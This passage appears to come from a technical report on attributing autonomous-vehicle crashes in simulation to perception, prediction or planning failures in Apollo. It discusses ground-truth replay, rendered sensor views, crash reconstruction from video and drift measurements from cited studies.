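In the run that ended in a collision, perception failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In most of the other unsafe runs, planning alternated between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. In the run attributed to prediction, Apollo wrongly expected the pedestrian to walk around the car.

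A failure seen in simulation can also occur on a real car, but for a different reason. Both unsafe versions led to failures with different suspected causes, although the settings stayed the same. If ground-truth replay had attributed the simulated failure to planning, that verdict would not have applied to the collision on the track, assuming the collision's suspected cause was right.

Reruns could have tested these diagnoses. Before the collision, the car braked and then repeatedly inched forward while the pedestrian hesitated. It may have done this because she kept disappearing from the object list, or because the planner kept changing its decision, as it did in other runs. A rerun that kept her in the list throughout would have shown whether the collision would have happened without the missed detection. The runs attributed to planning needed the same check, because an unstable object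 list can also make a planner keep changing its decision.

The researchers resimulated four of the track runs, five times each, using the pedestrian's actual timing. But they compared only the car's paths, not its object lists. For the collision run, the simulated paths differed from the real one by about 11 at the worst point, on a scale that counts a metre and a second equally. The five simulated paths differed from each other by only 3.7. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't correctly model a slight uphill slope. Before replacing any module, the tester would have had to check that the missed detection and the collision recurred in simulation.

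### Rerunning an event that really happened

Starting from a real recording avoids one of the two questions, because the perception error certainly happened. The tester still has to find out whether the crash depended on it, and this requires turning the recording into a simulation that can respond to a change. As with the Tempe crash, the recorded sensor data are enough only until the car first drives differently. How much a simulator must supply after that depends on the rerun:

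| Rerun | Does it need rendered sensor data? |
|---|---|
| No change | Yes, mostly from near the recorded path |
| True perception, original planner | No |
| Real perception, alternative planner | Yes, from wherever the new planner drives |
| True perception, alternative planner | No |

The runs with true perception need no images if the tester also replaces everything else that planning receives from the sensors. Rendering errors then don't affect them, but their results depend entirely on how accurately the tester knows where everything was.

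A recording doesn't contain exact positions, so the tester has to reconstruct the ground truth. If the "true" object list comes from the car's own sensors, it may omit a pedestrian the car missed. Other sources have errors too. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, reconstructed crashes in China from videos, estimating a car's speed from the number of frames it took to travel between two points.

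Suppose the points are 6 metres apart and the video has 25 frames per second. A car that takes 10 frames is travelling at 15 metres per second. If the count is wrong by one frame, the speed could be 13.6 or 16.7 metres per second. For a planner that reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the stopping distance then ranges from 22 to 31 metres. The tester should repeat the replay across this range of speeds, because a verdict that holds at only one of them is not reliable.

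**Views from new positions.** If the rerun car brakes earlier or moves sideways, the simulator has to render camera images from positions where none were recorded. Lindström and colleagues moved the rendered viewpoint sideways and tested a version of BEVFormer trained to tolerate rendering errors. Its agreement with its detections on the original images fell from 77 per cent to 68 at 1 metre and 60 at 2 metres. They had no real images from the new positions, so they could not tell how much of the fall came from poor rendering and how much from views that would have been harder for the detector even in real images.

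*The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests views rendered up to 3 metres to the side by checking whether a detector still finds traffic signs whose positions are known from a map. It warns that the usual measures of image quality often miss distortions that affect detection. Other road users must also be rendered from new angles, but a recording may show only one side of a parked car. *RECAST* (2026) describes a method that generates the whole vehicle from a single recorded image. The unseen side may look realistic, but the recording contains no evidence that it is correct.

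*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) compares a renderer that reconstructs recordings with a model that generates new video. The reconstructed video quickly became less realistic as the car left its recorded path, while the generated video remained more stable. The generative model also ranked driving systems in the same order as the reconstruction. That is useful for choosing between systems, but attribution depends on the detector missing the same pedestrian in the same frame, and a ranking can be correct without that.

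Zeng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting*, measured how rendered sensor data changes a car's driving. They resimulated 50 recorded clips in which the car followed another vehicle or another vehicle cut in. In one set of runs, planning received the recorded perception results, adjusted to the car's new position. In the other, the perception software worked on rendered camera and lidar data. The table shows how far the simulated car ended up from the real one along the road:

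| Situation | Perception results | Median drift | Drift exceeded in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following | Recorded | 0.70 m | 0.81 m |
| Following | From rendered data | 0.85 m | 3.33 m |
| Cut-in | Recorded | 3.19 m | 3.20 m |
| Cut-in | From rendered data | 0.90 m | 5.36 m |

Zeng, Du and colleagues consider the difference small compared with the average distances driven, 110 metres for following and 180 for cut-ins. For attribution, the drift in metres matters more, because a drift of 5.36 metres could reverse the result of the earlier example, in which true perception let the car stop 5 metres short of an obstacle. The median for cut-ins was lower with rendered data, perhaps because errors from different parts of the simulation partly cancelled out. A simulated car can therefore end up in the right place with a wrong object list.

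The tester can check for this by first running the perception software on rendered data along the original path. If the software doesn't repeat the recorded error, the rendering isn't good enough to study that error. The tester can still add the recorded error to the true object list, with the drawbacks described earlier.

A recording shows only how other people responded to what the car actually did. Zhou put Apollo 7.0 in place of the rear driver in simulated rear-end crashes and made the car in front follow a predetermined path. Fixing the front car's path is reasonable for these crashes, because a driver braking for something ahead seldom reacts to the car behind. It would be much less reasonable for a merging crash, where either driver might have given way.

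The study began with 143 real crashes, but instead of replaying each one, Zhou recombined four settings (both cars' speeds, the distance between them and the front car's braking) into 60,480 scenarios on a dry, straight road in clear daylight. Of the original crashes, 28 per cent happened outside daytime and 22 per cent involved something blocking the view. The scenarios therefore leave out many of the situations in which perception is most likely to fail. They can show whether Apollo would have avoided a rear-end crash in good conditions, but a low share of perception failures among them would not mean that perception rarely causes crashes.

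When an event involves an interaction with another driver, the tester can rerun it with several plausible reactions from that driver. If ground-truth perception prevents the crash only when the other driver brakes within half a second, the verdict depends on an assumption about that driver as well as on the missed detection.
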